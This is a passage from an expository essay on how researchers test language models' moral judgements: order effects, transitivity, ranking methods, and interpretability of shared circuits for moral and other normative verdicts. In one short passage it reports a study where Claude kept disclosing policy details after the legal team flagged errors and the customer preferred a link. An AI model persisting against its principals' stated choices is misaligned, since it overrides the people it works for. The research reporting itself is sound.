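One objection is that people would fail some of these tests too. Wasson and colleagues note that human moral judgments shift with the order of scenarios and the wording of questions, and they consider it unsettled whether these effects are larger in models. Shaw and colleagues drew on situationism, the view that circumstances explain people's behaviour better than character does. In the experiments they cite, shoppers were more helpful near pleasant smells, and lawnmower noise made people less helpful. Such results are not usually taken to show that people have no moral views.

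The reply is right that a shift after an irrelevant change doesn't by itself show that a model lacks moral judgment, since judgment can be noisy. But the smell and lawnmower experiments measured whether people helped, not their verdicts on what is right, and critics of situationism dispute how much such experiments prove. The size of the shifts also matters. Rewording the Reddit scenarios in Cheung and colleagues' study moved every model's answers more than twice as far as people's.

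Knowing that human choices are unstable also doesn't help anyone predict what a model will do. If a model's choice depends on whether the user is writing an essay or a video script, a hospital can't rely on a preference measured without either context, even if people are inconsistent in the same way.

Shaw and colleagues compared their results with earlier human experiments and did not test people on the same stories and dilemmas, which would be worth doing. If people also became 12 points less likely to choose the obviously right action after reading about the man at the train station, Qwen's drop would be weak evidence that it doesn't make moral judgments. If people moved by only a point or two, as GPT-4.1 did, Qwen's drop could not be excused as something people do too.

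## From single choices to a moral ranking

Most published tests use more than one pair of acts because the researchers want a ranking, such as a list of the wrongs a model treats as worst, or a finding that it puts privacy above creativity. Suppose a tester adds a third act to the dog and pension item: "A man reads his brother's diary." The model now makes three choices (kick or forgery, forgery or diary, kick or diary), and the tester has to combine them into one list.

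### Counting wins

The simplest method is to count wins. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) takes every pair of values that appear in the same everyday dilemma and calculates how often the model prefers one to the other. A value's score is its average win rate against all the other values.

Other studies use Elo ratings, a system designed for chess players. Every option starts with the same rating, often 1,000, and the ratings R predict each comparison:

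P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, used 3,000 dilemmas to rank 16 values and found that models generally put privacy high and creativity low. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), which reuses the dilemmas, explains that each one is scored as a match, won by the value attached to the chosen action. The winner takes points from the loser, and takes more if the ratings had predicted that it would lose. One action can carry several values, so a win doesn't show which of them the model acted on.

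These methods produce a ranking even when no ranking fits the model's choices. Suppose the model picks the kick as worse than the forgery with probability 0.9, the forgery as worse than the diary with probability 0.6, and the diary as worse than the kick with probability 0.6. The average win rates are 0.65 for the kick, 0.50 for the diary and 0.35 for the forgery, which looks like a clear order. But when the model compares the pairs directly, it usually picks the diary as worse than the kick and the forgery as worse than the diary.

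### What a cycle rules out

Those three choices form a cycle. If each act had a degree of wrongness u, then u(kick) > u(forgery) > u(diary) > u(kick), so the kick would have to be worse than itself. No ranking can represent such choices, so a ranking requires transitive choices.

Wasson and colleagues describe a system that selects military targets. Hitting target A would make civilians watch soldiers die, hitting B would destroy an ally's tank, and hitting C would destroy a religious site. If the system judges A worse than B, B worse than C and C worse than A, it may offer a good reason for each choice, but it can't have made all three choices by avoiding the worse wrong each time.

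It is less clear whether a cycle also rules out moral judgement. Overcoming Bias' *Intransitivity Is Invisible* discusses a book by the philosopher Larry Temkin, who argues that moral intuitions are often intransitive, so people must give up either transitivity or some strong intuitions. Someone might also compare one pair of acts by the pain they cause and another pair by their dishonesty. Even so, a tester who finds cycles has no basis for publishing a ranking of the model's moral priorities.

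A single cycle can arise by chance, because people and models don't always give the same answer to the same question. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) argues that claims of intransitive preferences need evidence beyond reasonable doubt. Researchers therefore test whether choice probabilities fit a ranking, and must decide how much inconsistency to allow.

### Seven principles and five models

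Wasson and colleagues paired wrongs from the Moral Foundations Vignettes, each violating one of seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They used human ratings to sort the wrongs into six blocks, from most to least serious, with one wrong per principle in each block. In the fourth block, for example, a woman swerves to run over a squirrel (physical care), a morgue employee eats pizza off a dead body (sanctity) and a coach's wife sponsors a bake sale for a rival team (loyalty).

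The researchers showed five models all 21 pairs of seven wrongs, each in both orders, with reasoning switched off, and used the first-token probabilities. Six blocks in two orders gave 12 sets of 21 probabilities per model, or 60 sets across the five models. They checked each set against three standards.

The weak utility model requires one ranking that the language model follows at least half the time on every pair, so a preference of 51% counts. The high certainty model raises this threshold to 90%.

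The general random utility model allows a language model to have several rankings and draw one of them for each choice. Suppose it draws each of these rankings a third of the time: kick, forgery, diary; forgery, diary, kick; and diary, kick, forgery. Then the kick beats the forgery, the forgery beats the diary, and the diary beats the kick, each two times in three. The majority choices form a cycle, although every ranking is transitive.

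Some patterns don't fit any mixture of rankings. If the kick always beats the forgery and the forgery always beats the diary, every ranking in the mixture puts the kick above the diary, so the kick must always beat the diary too. In general, for any three acts:

P(A beats B) + P(B beats C) − P(A beats C) ≤ 1

With seven acts, this condition is necessary but not sufficient, so the researchers listed all 5,040 possible rankings and used software to search for a weighted mixture of them that reproduces the 21 probabilities.

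| Model | One ranking | One ranking, followed 90% of the time | Mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| All models | 36 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 13 of 60 |

The 36 sets that fit one ranking show that the choices have some structure. There are 2,097,152 ways to make 21 either-or choices, and only 5,040 of them (0.24%) contain no cycle, so a model that chose at random would almost never fit one ranking. But the rankings were mostly weak. DeepSeek's choices fit a ranking in nine sets, and it didn't follow that ranking 90% of the time in any of them.

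The low score for mixtures is harder to interpret because the test allows almost no error. If a model picks A over B and B over C with a probability of 0.99 each, and A over C with 0.95, the formula gives 0.99 + 0.99 − 0.95 = 1.03. The set fails even though the model is nearly certain about every pair. The only Llama 4 set that met the 90% standard failed the mixture test, so at least one of the 47 failures came from a decisive ranking. It would help to know how far each set lies from the nearest mixture.

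The same problem affects the comparison with people. In *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment*, Regenwetter, Currie and colleagues (2025) tested 28 people against the same three standards. Everyone's choices were consistent with one ranking and with a mixture of rankings, while the strict standard performed poorly. However, researchers estimate a person's probabilities from repeated choices, and estimation error can hide small violations. Wasson and colleagues calculated their models' probabilities directly, so even tiny violations counted.

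### Rankings that depend on the order

Reversing the order of the two acts changed the ranking, or the cycles where there was no ranking, in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and block. In 8 of the 30, it changed whether the choices fit a single ranking.

Some of these changes are minor. In the most serious block, GPT-5.2 only swapped authority and sanctity, in fifth and sixth place. Others are large. In Gemini's fifth block, physical care ranked first and loyalty last in one order, and reversing the order almost exactly reversed the ranking. People's moral preferences sometimes reverse too. In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues (2024) found across six studies with 719 people that which of two actions seems more moral can depend on how the question is asked.

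Position bias alone can produce a ranking. Suppose a tester always lists the kick before the forgery, and both before the diary. A model that always answers "1" then ranks the acts kick, forgery, diary, with no cycles and complete certainty. If the tester reverses the order, the ranking reverses too. A tester who used only one order would report this as a decisive moral ranking.

Wasson and colleagues leave open whether switching reasoning on would make the choices more transitive. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) give some reason to expect that it would in *Sparks of Rationality*, where they found that models that think before answering comply better with four axioms of rational choice, including transitivity. But their tests covered rational choice in general, and reasoning might not help as much when two moral principles conflict.

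### What averaging hides

Testers often pool answers from many items before looking for a ranking. To test the effect of pooling, Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 probabilities for every pair of principles. Four of the five models then fit both a single ranking and a mixture of rankings, including Gemini, which had not fit a mixture in any set on its own. All four ranked violations of physical care as the worst and violations of loyalty as the least bad, as most people did in the human study.

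For Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, the pooled ranking did not match the ranking from any of the 12 separate sets. The paper reports the same for GPT-5.2, but its tables show that GPT-5.2 gave exactly the pooled ranking in both orders of the fourth block.

In the following example, averaging produces a ranking from sets that don't have one. Each number is the probability that the model picks the first act as worse.

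| | Kick over forgery | Forgery over diary | Kick over diary | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 | Cycle |
| Set 2 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.9 | Cycle |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.525 | 0.65 | Kick, forgery, diary |

In the first set, the kick beats the forgery, the forgery beats the diary, and the diary beats the kick. The second set has the same cycle in the opposite direction. Averaging the two sets produces a consistent ranking, which neither set has on its own.

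Averaging two sets of probabilities that each give a ranking can also produce a cycle. In the order of the table's columns, the probabilities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 rank the acts kick, forgery, diary, and the probabilities 0.2, 0.9 and 0 rank them forgery, diary, kick. Their averages, 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45, form a cycle. This may partly explain why Llama 4's pooled choices still contained cycles. Averaging sets that each fit a mixture, however, always gives another mixture, so pooling can make a model pass the mixture test but can't make it fail.

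Wasson and colleagues call the pooled order illusory, which is right if they mean that models don't apply this order in every choice. But averaging can also reveal a weak tendency, and there is some evidence that it did here. Averaged over the six blocks, the human ratings of the vignettes put the principles in the order physical care, sanctity, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty. The pooled ranking of GPT-5.2 and Gemini is the same except that emotional care and liberty are swapped. These models may have been responding, noisily, to how bad each act sounded. That would be a real tendency, but it wouldn't show that they rank care above loyalty as principles, because the examples of harm were more serious than the examples of disloyalty in every block.

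Wasson and colleagues averaged over both the two orders of each item and the different blocks. Averaging the two orders is ordinary counterbalancing, but averaging across blocks combines different wrongs. Averaging only the two orders within each block, then testing the 30 results, would show how many of the cycles come from position. For now, testers should check each block separately and report how many blocks share the pooled ranking.

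### The case for a "moral mind"

An older study, Seror's *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (2025), reached a more favourable conclusion by a lower standard. In October 2024, Seror tested 39 models on five statements, such as that it is acceptable to withhold the truth to prevent emotional harm, using a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). After one unrestricted round, each model completed 160 rounds in which it had to pick one of 100 ready-made sets of answers.

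The sets in a round were like shopping baskets with the same total price, so moving one answer further in a given direction meant moving another less far. The rate of this trade-off changed between rounds, as prices would. If a model picks basket X when it could have afforded Y, and later picks Y when it could have bought X with money left over, no utility function explains both choices. In economics, the generalised axiom of revealed preference rules out such contradictions, including those that arise over longer chains of choices.

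Seror measured how close each model came to satisfying the axiom and compared the result with those of 1,000 simulated choosers that picked at random from the same options. Seven of the 39 models came closer to satisfying it than 95% of the random choosers. Seror concludes that at least one model from each major provider behaved as if it had approximately stable moral preferences.

Seven models passed, more than the two or so expected by chance. But 32 failed, and doing better than random choice is not a demanding test. The models that passed had ideal answers close to the middle of the scale, between 2.2 and 3.06. A model that always picks the basket nearest the midpoint would make very consistent choices without having a view on any of the five statements. Seror also cautions that models may give consistent answers only by imitating moral talk in their training data.

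### Several rankings in one model

Standard scoring treats a cycle as noise around one ranking. It often uses the Bradley–Terry model, a close relative of the Thurstonian model in *Utility Engineering*, which gives each option a score θ:

P(A beats B) = e^θA / (e^θA + e^θB)

Under this formula, if A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, A must beat C at least 70% of the time. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* tested this requirement on seven open models. In nearly all cases, the violations were too large for one ranking with independent noise to explain. For example, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. The violations remained when the researchers held the wording and the order of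 the options fixed.

The researchers then fitted a mixture of several Bradley–Terry rankings, each with its own weight, and allowed for coin-flip answers. On the Moral Machine dilemmas, Gemma 4 31B needed only one ranking, DeepSeek-R1 14B needed almost five, and human data needed between two and three. The ranking with the most weight (59%) favors children and pregnant women, and another (26%) favors doctors and executives. In most cases, the mixture predicted choices on new pairs at least as well as a single ranking did, with the largest gains on the Moral Machine and on a difficult factual task.

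The researchers describe a model as a "parliament of thoughts", whose members hold different but coherent values. Their own factual tasks give a reason to doubt this. It also took several rankings to fit DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers about which of two US cities was larger. Denver, the 19th largest city, came third in two of these rankings and 41st in the main one. That difference reflects confusion about Denver rather than different values, and a second ranking in a moral test could likewise come from confusion about a few items. The formula also doesn't account for the wording and order of the question, so a ranking might apply to only one version of the prompt.

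The results of Wasson and colleagues also raise a problem for this view. Every pattern the fitted formula can produce is a mixture of rankings, so it can't exactly reproduce any of the 47 sets that failed their mixture test. The two studies used different models, and some of those failures may have been tiny. Even so, nobody has yet shown that the hidden rankings correspond to anything inside a model. The researchers suggest checking them against the model's written reasoning or its internal activity.

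### Adding up a person's acts

Even a reliable ranking of single acts may not predict how a model judges someone who has done several things. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, asked ten models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2, which of two people is morally better. In one part, each person had done one of 229 acts, and in the other, each had done two. They calculated Elo ratings for the acts and for 160 two-act profiles.

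The sum of the two acts' ratings explained 73% of the variation in the profiles' ratings. The rest was partly systematic. In all ten models, a person with one extreme virtue and one minor wrong, such as someone who rescued a stranger from a fire but punched a friend, was rated higher than a person with two minor virtues. The average gap was 35 points, although the two groups' summed ratings were almost equal (2,119 and 2,120). Under the Elo formula, a 35-point lead means winning 55% of the time, so the effect is consistent but small. When 25 people judged five such comparisons, they agreed with the models in 62% of choices.

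Elo would have produced ratings even from cyclic choices, but ratings that reflected no real order would be unlikely to predict a separate set of choices this well. The models therefore seem to order acts reliably when the acts range from heroism to serious crime. Wasson and colleagues, by contrast, compared wrongs of roughly similar seriousness.

A high average rating for acts concerning a principle may not mean that a model values that principle most. Acts concerning authority had the highest average in eight of the ten models, but violations of authority were among the least bad in the pooled rankings of Wasson and colleagues. Both results may arise because defying authority is usually a mild wrong, so people who do it look better than people who commit other wrongs.

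### Perfect order without moral judgement

A model that always picks the shorter text makes transitive choices, and so does one that always picks the act whose description comes first alphabetically. The alphabetical model would rank the forgery ("forges") above the kick ("kicks") and the kick above reading the diary ("reads"). Its probabilities would all be 0 or 1, and reversing the presentation order would not change its choices. It would meet all three of Wasson and colleagues' standards in all 12 sets, which none of the real models did.

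Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, notes that coherence doesn't restrict a model's objective, so a model can pass every coherence test while pursuing a terrible goal or a silly one, such as ranking options alphabetically.

Rewording the acts would expose the alphabetical rule. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, include rewording in a set of four structural conditions, which they use to measure moral competence without deciding which answers are right. The conditions are:

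- Stability: rewording the situation doesn't change the choice.
- Monotonicity: as one stake rises, such as the harm from a leak, the choice may change in one direction but not go back and forth.
- Decisiveness: repeated runs of the same situation don't split close to 50–50.
- Pareto viability: the model picks an option that everyone involved prefers and the relevant authority allows.

One study tested nine models as software agents in three scripted dilemmas, each with a single choice. In one, the agent has to decide whether to stop a chemical leak before it has legal approval. Each dilemma had five wordings and five levels of stakes. Rewording alone changed how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 took an action by up to 99 percentage points, and for eight of the nine models the rate varied by more than 50 points in at least one dilemma.

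The overall score for a dilemma is the geometric mean of the four conditions, so a zero on any one of them gives zero overall. The models averaged between 0.53 and 0.75 across the dilemmas. The score doesn't depend on which side a model takes. When a customer asked a finance company's agent about its data policy, Claude almost always disclosed the details and scored 0.81, while Kimi K2.6 mostly followed the company's preference for sending a link and scored 0.80.

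Libert and colleagues acknowledge that holding a firm preference may be the easiest way to score well. In the finance dilemma, Claude kept disclosing details even after the legal team had reported errors in the documents and the customer had asked to read the policy online. Its score for Pareto viability was 0.43, but the other three scores were about 1, so the geometric mean of the four was about 0.81.

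The action is right in half of the clear-cut cases and wrong in the other half, so a model that never changes its answer gets 50% of them right, which counts as zero for Pareto viability. Obedience is harder to detect. In the chemical leak dilemma, several smaller models consistently deferred to the engineer, however high the stakes, and handled the clear-cut cases correctly. Llama 3.3 scored 1.00 on this dilemma, but a model that did whatever the people in charge wanted could get the same score without weighing the harm from the leak.

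## Telling moral judgement from other kinds of evaluation

Even if the model picks the kick as morally worse than the forgery in both orders, under every paraphrase and with a neutral answer on offer, two explanations that don't involve moral judgement remain. The model may apply one general sense of good and bad to cruelty, rude remarks, foolish bets and ugly buildings alike. Or it may be reacting to the word "morally" in the question, for example by choosing whichever act is more often discussed near that word.

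A test made only of moral items can't rule out either explanation, because a morally worse act is usually also worse in a general way. The tester needs items that are bad in non-moral ways, and first has to know whether moral judgement differs from other kinds of evaluation.

### Swings and pyjamas

Psychologists have disagreed since the 1970s about how to tell people's moral judgements from their other evaluations. The debate began when Elliot Turiel argued that even young children treat moral wrongs differently from breaches of convention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* describes his test. A child hears about someone who pushes a schoolmate off a swing, or who wears pyjamas to school. The experimenter asks whether the act is wrong, whether it would be wrong if the teacher allowed it, and whether it would be wrong in another school or country.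 By age four, most children in these studies said that pushing is wrong whatever the teacher says and wherever it happens, and explained this by the harm it does. They said that wearing pyjamas was wrong only if there was a rule against it. Turiel counted a judgement as moral if it didn't depend on authority or place, and held that such judgements concern harm, justice or rights.

Critics doubted that these signs identify moral judgements. The anthropologist Richard Shweder and his colleagues found that orthodox Hindus in Bhubaneswar, India, considered it a serious moral wrong for a son to eat chicken the day after his father's death. Turiel replied that the Hindus believed it would deny the father's soul salvation, so they did see harm in it. The philosopher Shaun Nichols found that American participants thought it wrong for a dinner guest to spit in his own water before drinking it, even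 if the host had said that anyone could. He attributed this to disgust. When other researchers repeated the experiment and asked about harm, 71% of participants said that the spitting negatively affected the other guests.

Newer evidence on children is mixed too. In *Young Children and Adults Show Differential Arousal to Moral and Conventional Transgressions*, Yucel, Hepach and Vaish (2020) found that three-year-olds, four-year-olds and students had different pupil responses when someone destroyed another person's artwork than when someone played a game wrongly. That fits Turiel's view, but ruined artwork may simply be more upsetting than a game played wrongly. In *No Fair!*, a study of children's ideas about fairness, 70% of four-year-olds said a moral wrong would still not be okay if the teacher allowed it, and 64% said the same of a breach of convention, a difference that was not statistically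 reliable.

The opposing view is that moral judgement is one use of a general capacity to evaluate. Sackris argues in *Dissolving the Moral-Conventional Distinction* that if people drew a meaningful distinction between moral and conventional wrongs, moral judgements should involve different brain activity from other judgements. Brain studies have found no area or process reserved for moral judgement, so he concludes that people draw no such distinction.

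The evidence about the brain seems reasonable, but it isn't enough to support the argument. A shop assistant uses the same arithmetic to add up prices and weights without confusing the two. Similarly, a person can use one process for two kinds of judgement and still know which kind they are making. This is hard to check in people, but researchers can examine a language model's internals for both the shared process and information about which kind of judgement is involved.

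### Signs of a general sense of good and bad

Some models mix up different kinds of value. Cho and colleagues' study of moral and grammatical ratings included a second set of sentences that combined a good or bad act with an irrelevant object. For example, someone donating a kidney notices a cheap or expensive watch on a nurse's wrist. The models rated the economic value of each sentence. In Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, these ratings correlated at 0.73 with moral ratings and only 0.24 with the objects' real prices. For GPT-5.4 nano, the correlations were 0.46 and 0.60.

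These numbers may exaggerate the confusion, since a model asked to value a whole sentence could reasonably price the kidney instead of the watch. The influence also ran mostly from moral judgement to price. In the three open models analysed in most detail, the price of the object did not affect moral ratings. This helps anyone measuring moral preferences, but the influence of moral judgement on price estimates makes control questions less trustworthy. If a tester asks which act is more costly and the model's answer partly reflects which act is worse, the model will seem less able to separate the two than it is.

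Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, looked for a common cause of different kinds of judgement inside Qwen2.5 14B. At each step of its processing, a model represents the text as long lists of numbers, called hidden states. The researchers had the model support or oppose 175 statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option" and found the direction in which its hidden states varied most. A statement's position along this direction correlated at 0.89 with the model's decision. Shifting the hidden state along the direction also changed whether the model called news headlines positive or negative, and which it chose of two words such as "correct" and "incorrect". The shift had no significant effect on the choice between "apple" and "banana". The direction was also almost perfectly aligned with one computed from true and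 false statements about the order of the alphabet.

The model seems to have one scale for what it approves of and what it accepts as true. But most of these tasks end in a favourable or unfavourable answer, so the direction may partly reflect the answer the model is about to give. None of the tasks compares moral judgement with other judgements of conduct, so they can't show whether the model treats cruelty differently from bad manners.

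### 227 pairs of phrases

Liga, Yu and Magnini made that comparison in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (November 2026). They wrote minimal pairs of short phrases, each pair with a better and a worse version.

| Kind of pair | Example (better / worse) | Pairs kept |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | Comforting / Mocking a crying child at the playground | 80 |
| Prudence | Inspecting / Forgetting the tent before the first camping trip | 37 |
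| Manners | Greeting / Avoiding the host when you arrive at a party | 22 |
| Taste | Trimming / Hacking the hedges in front of a historic mansion | 24 |
| Evidence | Verifying / Trusting a surprising statistic before citing it | 24 |
| Descriptive | The harvest after a season of steady rain / severe drought | 40 |

The normative pairs, which are about prudence, manners, taste and evidence, call for judging what someone does by a standard that is not moral. In the descriptive pairs, something is better or worse but nobody has done anything. The two versions of a pair always have the same number of tokens, and moral and normative pairs use the same sentence templates.

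Five annotators rated 242 pairs without knowing which kind each pair was. For each pair, they chose the better version and gave separate scores from 0 to 3 for how much the difference was a matter of morality, prudence, manners, taste and evidence. The researchers kept a pair only if at least four annotators matched the researchers' own judgement of which version was better and whether the standard was moral, some other standard or none. They set this rule before collecting ratings, and it removed 15 pairs. The remaining moral pairs had an average morality score of 2.8, compared with 0.2 for the pairs with a non-moral standard.

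The researchers then put each phrase in a prompt that ended in either "is morally" or just "is". Both prompts began with the same two sentences, about a sunny day being good and a flat tyre being bad, so that the model would continue with a judgement. To score each phrase, the researchers added up the probabilities of 14 favourable next words, such as "acceptable" and "good", and subtracted those of 14 unfavourable ones. The model's preference for the better version is the difference between its scores for the two versions. They tested 14 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

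### Copying one part of the model

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer contains attention heads, small components that bring information from earlier tokens to later ones. The base version of Llama 3.2 1B has 512 of them. To test whether a head affects a verdict, the researchers ran the model on the phrase about mocking the child, but replaced that head's output with its output from the phrase about comforting the child and kept everything else the same. If the model then became more likely to continue with "good", that head carries some of the information that distinguishes the two acts. Researchers call this method activation patching.

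Some pairs produce larger effects in every head, so the researchers compared shares instead of raw effects:

share of head h = |effect of h| / (sum of |effects| of all heads)

Suppose the absolute effects of all heads on one pair add up to 1.5. A head with an effect of 0.06 then has a 4% share. If ten heads together have an average share of 20% on both moral and normative pairs, the ratio of the two shares is 1, and the ten heads are no more involved in moral verdicts than in normative ones.

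An earlier search picked ten heads per model because they affected moral verdicts more than judgements of things like the weather in Paris, but these heads were just as involved in other normative judgements. In the original comparison, their share was 1.3 to 2.1 times as high on moral pairs in 13 of the 14 models, which on its own would suggest that they are specialised for morality. The new pairs compared moral verdicts, such as those on mocking the child, with another kind of normative judgement in the same sentence form, such as verdicts on avoiding the host. On these pairs, the ratio was 1.00 with the word "morally" (97.5% interval 0.92 to 1.07) and 0.90 without it (0.84 to 0.96).

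The models also depended on these heads for both kinds of verdict. With "morally" in the prompt, replacing the heads' output with its average reduced the typical model's preference for the better version by 23% on moral pairs and 28% on normative pairs. Without the word, the reductions were 18% and 21%. On 400 sentences from ETHICS, a public set of everyday moral scenarios, removing the heads reduced the difference between acceptable and unacceptable acts by 37% to 39%, compared with 1% to 3% for removing ten random heads.

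The heads may not be specific to conduct. In 58 extra pairs, something good or bad simply happens to a person, such as winning or losing a raffle. When the word "morally" was left out, the heads had the same share on these pairs as on the normative ones.

The evidence is weaker for forced-choice tests. The researchers also showed the two versions of each pair as "Option A" and "Option B" and had the model complete "I choose Option". Removing the heads reduced the preference for the better version by 24% on moral pairs and 21% on normative pairs, but in more than half of the models, removing at least one random set of ten heads reduced it as much. Models may therefore rely on other components to pick between labelled options, and those components may not be equally general.

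### The word "morally"

Besides the heads, the researchers studied features, which are recurring patterns in a model's hidden states that a separate program, a sparse autoencoder, learns to find. Other researchers have called a feature moral when it is stronger in moral text than in neutral text. Liga and colleagues had collected such features for seven of the models and tried them on the new pairs.

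Most of the features responded to the last word of the prompt, "morally". Descriptive phrases followed by that word, such as "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally", activated the features 70% to 99% as strongly as moral phrases did. When the prompt ended in "is" instead, activation on moral phrases fell to between 1% and 33% of its earlier level. Ending in "socially" produced about half as much activation as ending in "morally", and starting the sentence with "Morally speaking" produced hardly more than leaving the word out. The autoencoders captured little of the difference between the two versions in each pair, so the models may contain moral features that this method missed.

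The word also changed the verdicts. Here are the median preferences for the better version, on a scale where 2 is the maximum:

| Prompt ends in | Moral pairs | Normative pairs | Descriptive pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| "is morally" | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| "is" | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.64 |

A tester who used only the first version would conclude that these models detect moral differences much more clearly than differences in manners or taste. Without the word "morally", the gap nearly disappears. That doesn't make the first row an error, since "morally" doesn't suit a harvest and a sensible speaker would also be less sure how to finish that sentence. But some or all of the moral pairs' advantage may come from how well the word fits the phrase, and the researchers' tests could not fully separate this fit from moral content. The first row is therefore only weak evidence that the models are especially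 sensitive to moral content.

### Knowing which standard applies

The models used the same attention heads for every kind of verdict, but they could tell the kinds apart. Each prompt gave five example sentences, then a phrase followed by "is a matter of". For 81% to 92% of the prompts, the models rated the annotators' standard as the most probable of the five options, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

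The researchers also looked for this information in the eight smallest models when the prompt asked only whether something was good or bad. They found a direction in the hidden state, linked to words such as "morality" and "ethics", that separated moral from normative pairs almost perfectly. In seven of the eight models, removing that direction or swapping it for the direction of another standard weakened the moral verdicts by 2% to 11%, and weakened the other verdicts less or not at all.

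A contribution of a few per cent is small, but it is probably an underestimate because the researchers changed the hidden state at only one layer and position, and the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

They also wrote 23 pairs of scenarios that differ only in who bears the consequences. In one pair, someone drives off without fastening either their child's seatbelt or their own. Across the 28 combinations of 14 models and two prompts, the act that endangered someone else was judged more harshly in 11 and less harshly in none. The other 17 showed no clear difference. With only 23 pairs, the test could have missed some real differences, but a strong moral concern for other people should have appeared in more than 11 combinations.

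### Controls for a behavioural test

Most testers can't patch heads in the models they care about, but the same design works with answers alone. Its main addition is a set of non-moral normative items, which serve the same purpose as the eyeless block in the infant experiments. These items need the same form as the moral ones, including length and sentence structure, and every item should go into the same question.

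The most informative items set two standards against each other:

(1) A man takes a few coins from his neighbour's coat.

(2) A man loses all his own savings on one horse.

The coins are the smaller loss but the clearer moral wrong, while the bet is more foolish. Suppose the tester asks four questions about this pair. The table gives invented figures for how often three models would pick the coins.

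| Question | General sense of bad | Reaction to "morally" | Separate standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which is worse? | 30% | 30% | 55% |
| Which is morally worse? | 30% | 90% | 90% |
| Which is more foolish? | 30% | 30% | 10% |
| Which gives another person more right to complain? | 30% | 30% | 90% |

The second model would pass a test that used only the word "morally", but it fails the last question, which asks about much the same thing without the word. The tester should add pairs of the opposite kind, such as emptying a neighbour's savings account and losing a few coins on a horse race. A model with only a general sense of bad would call the theft both more immoral and more foolish.

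Asking the question without "morally" doesn't conflict with the advice to keep the word in every paraphrase. Paraphrases measure how much the answer varies when the question stays the same. Leaving the word out changes the question, so the tester should run that version as a separate condition and report both results.

People should rate the items on each standard separately, without knowing which category the tester had in mind. For the dog and pension item, the standards should include law and disgust, which Liga and colleagues did not use. The kick may seem repulsive as well as wrong, and the forgery is a crime. If raters see the forgery mainly as a legal matter, the item compares a moral wrong with a legal one, and a preference for the kick is weak evidence of how the model weighs two moral wrongs. The tester should set the rule for dropping items before seeing any ratings or model answers.

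Another safeguard is to use different items for selection and testing. Testers often try several wordings or item sets and keep those that show the clearest difference between moral and other items. If a tester tries 20 wordings that have no real effect and measures each with a standard error of 3 points, the largest difference will still average about 5.6 points. On new items, the difference for that wording will average zero. Liga and colleagues picked attention heads on half of the moral pairs and tested them on the other half, then did the same with normative pairs. With "morally" in the prompt, the first set favoured moral pairs by a ratio of 1.04 and the second favoured normative pairs by 1.01, so neither set was very specialised. A tester could run the same check on wordings.

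Turiel's questions are a useful supplement. After the model has condemned the kick, the tester can ask whether it would be all right in a town with no law against it, and can ask the same about a breach of manners that the host has allowed. But these are yes-or-no questions, and a model biased towards "no" will appear to treat every wrong as moral. *Psychopaths and blame* describes a similar pattern in a small and disputed study of psychopaths, who tended to say that no wrong would be acceptable, whoever allowed it. The tester therefore has to ask the question in both directions ("Would it be all right?" and "Would it still be wrong?") and use new examples, because hitting, swings and pyjamas have been in psychology textbooks for decades.

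### What a shared mechanism implies

The results on attention heads count against these models having a separate circuit for morality. They count against moral competence only if the verdicts don't rest on relevant considerations, such as the child's distress or the neighbour's ownership of the coins. A model could represent those facts in one place and then produce the verdict "bad" with the same components it uses for a social blunder, and this overlap would not undermine its moral competence.

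It would be a problem if the earlier step had no effect and the model responded only to how unpleasant the phrase sounds. The seatbelt twins test this directly, and the models did only moderately well. The models can name the standard, so they have the relevant information, but a model can know that a matter is moral and still judge it by its general unpleasantness. Removing this information caused a loss of a few per cent, which suggests that at least the smaller models use it to some extent.

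The same results weaken the inference Sackris draws from brain studies. These models use shared mechanisms for moral and conventional verdicts but still classify the two correctly most of the time, so a shared process is compatible with a real distinction. The results don't show that people draw the distinction as Turiel described, and Liga and colleagues take no position on that.

Some researchers do find structure particular to morality. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) trained six detectors on open models, one for each type of moral concern, such as care, fairness and loyalty. The directions these detectors learned had an average cosine similarity of 0.26 (0 means unrelated and 1 identical), higher than that of a matched set of non-moral concepts. They may overlap because all six are moral, or because each separates something pleasant from something unpleasant.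 Detectors for manners and prudence, built the same way, would help decide between these explanations.

Liga and colleagues computed a direction from normative pairs alone and added it to the hidden states of 14 models. All 14 then gave more favourable verdicts on moral, normative and descriptive pairs. Because these judgements share a mechanism, anything in a prompt that makes a model harsher about manners could also make it harsher about morals. This might explain why unpleasant stories led the small model Qwen3 4B to call more everyday acts wrong, although nobody has traced that effect to the shared direction.

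### Small open models and frontier models

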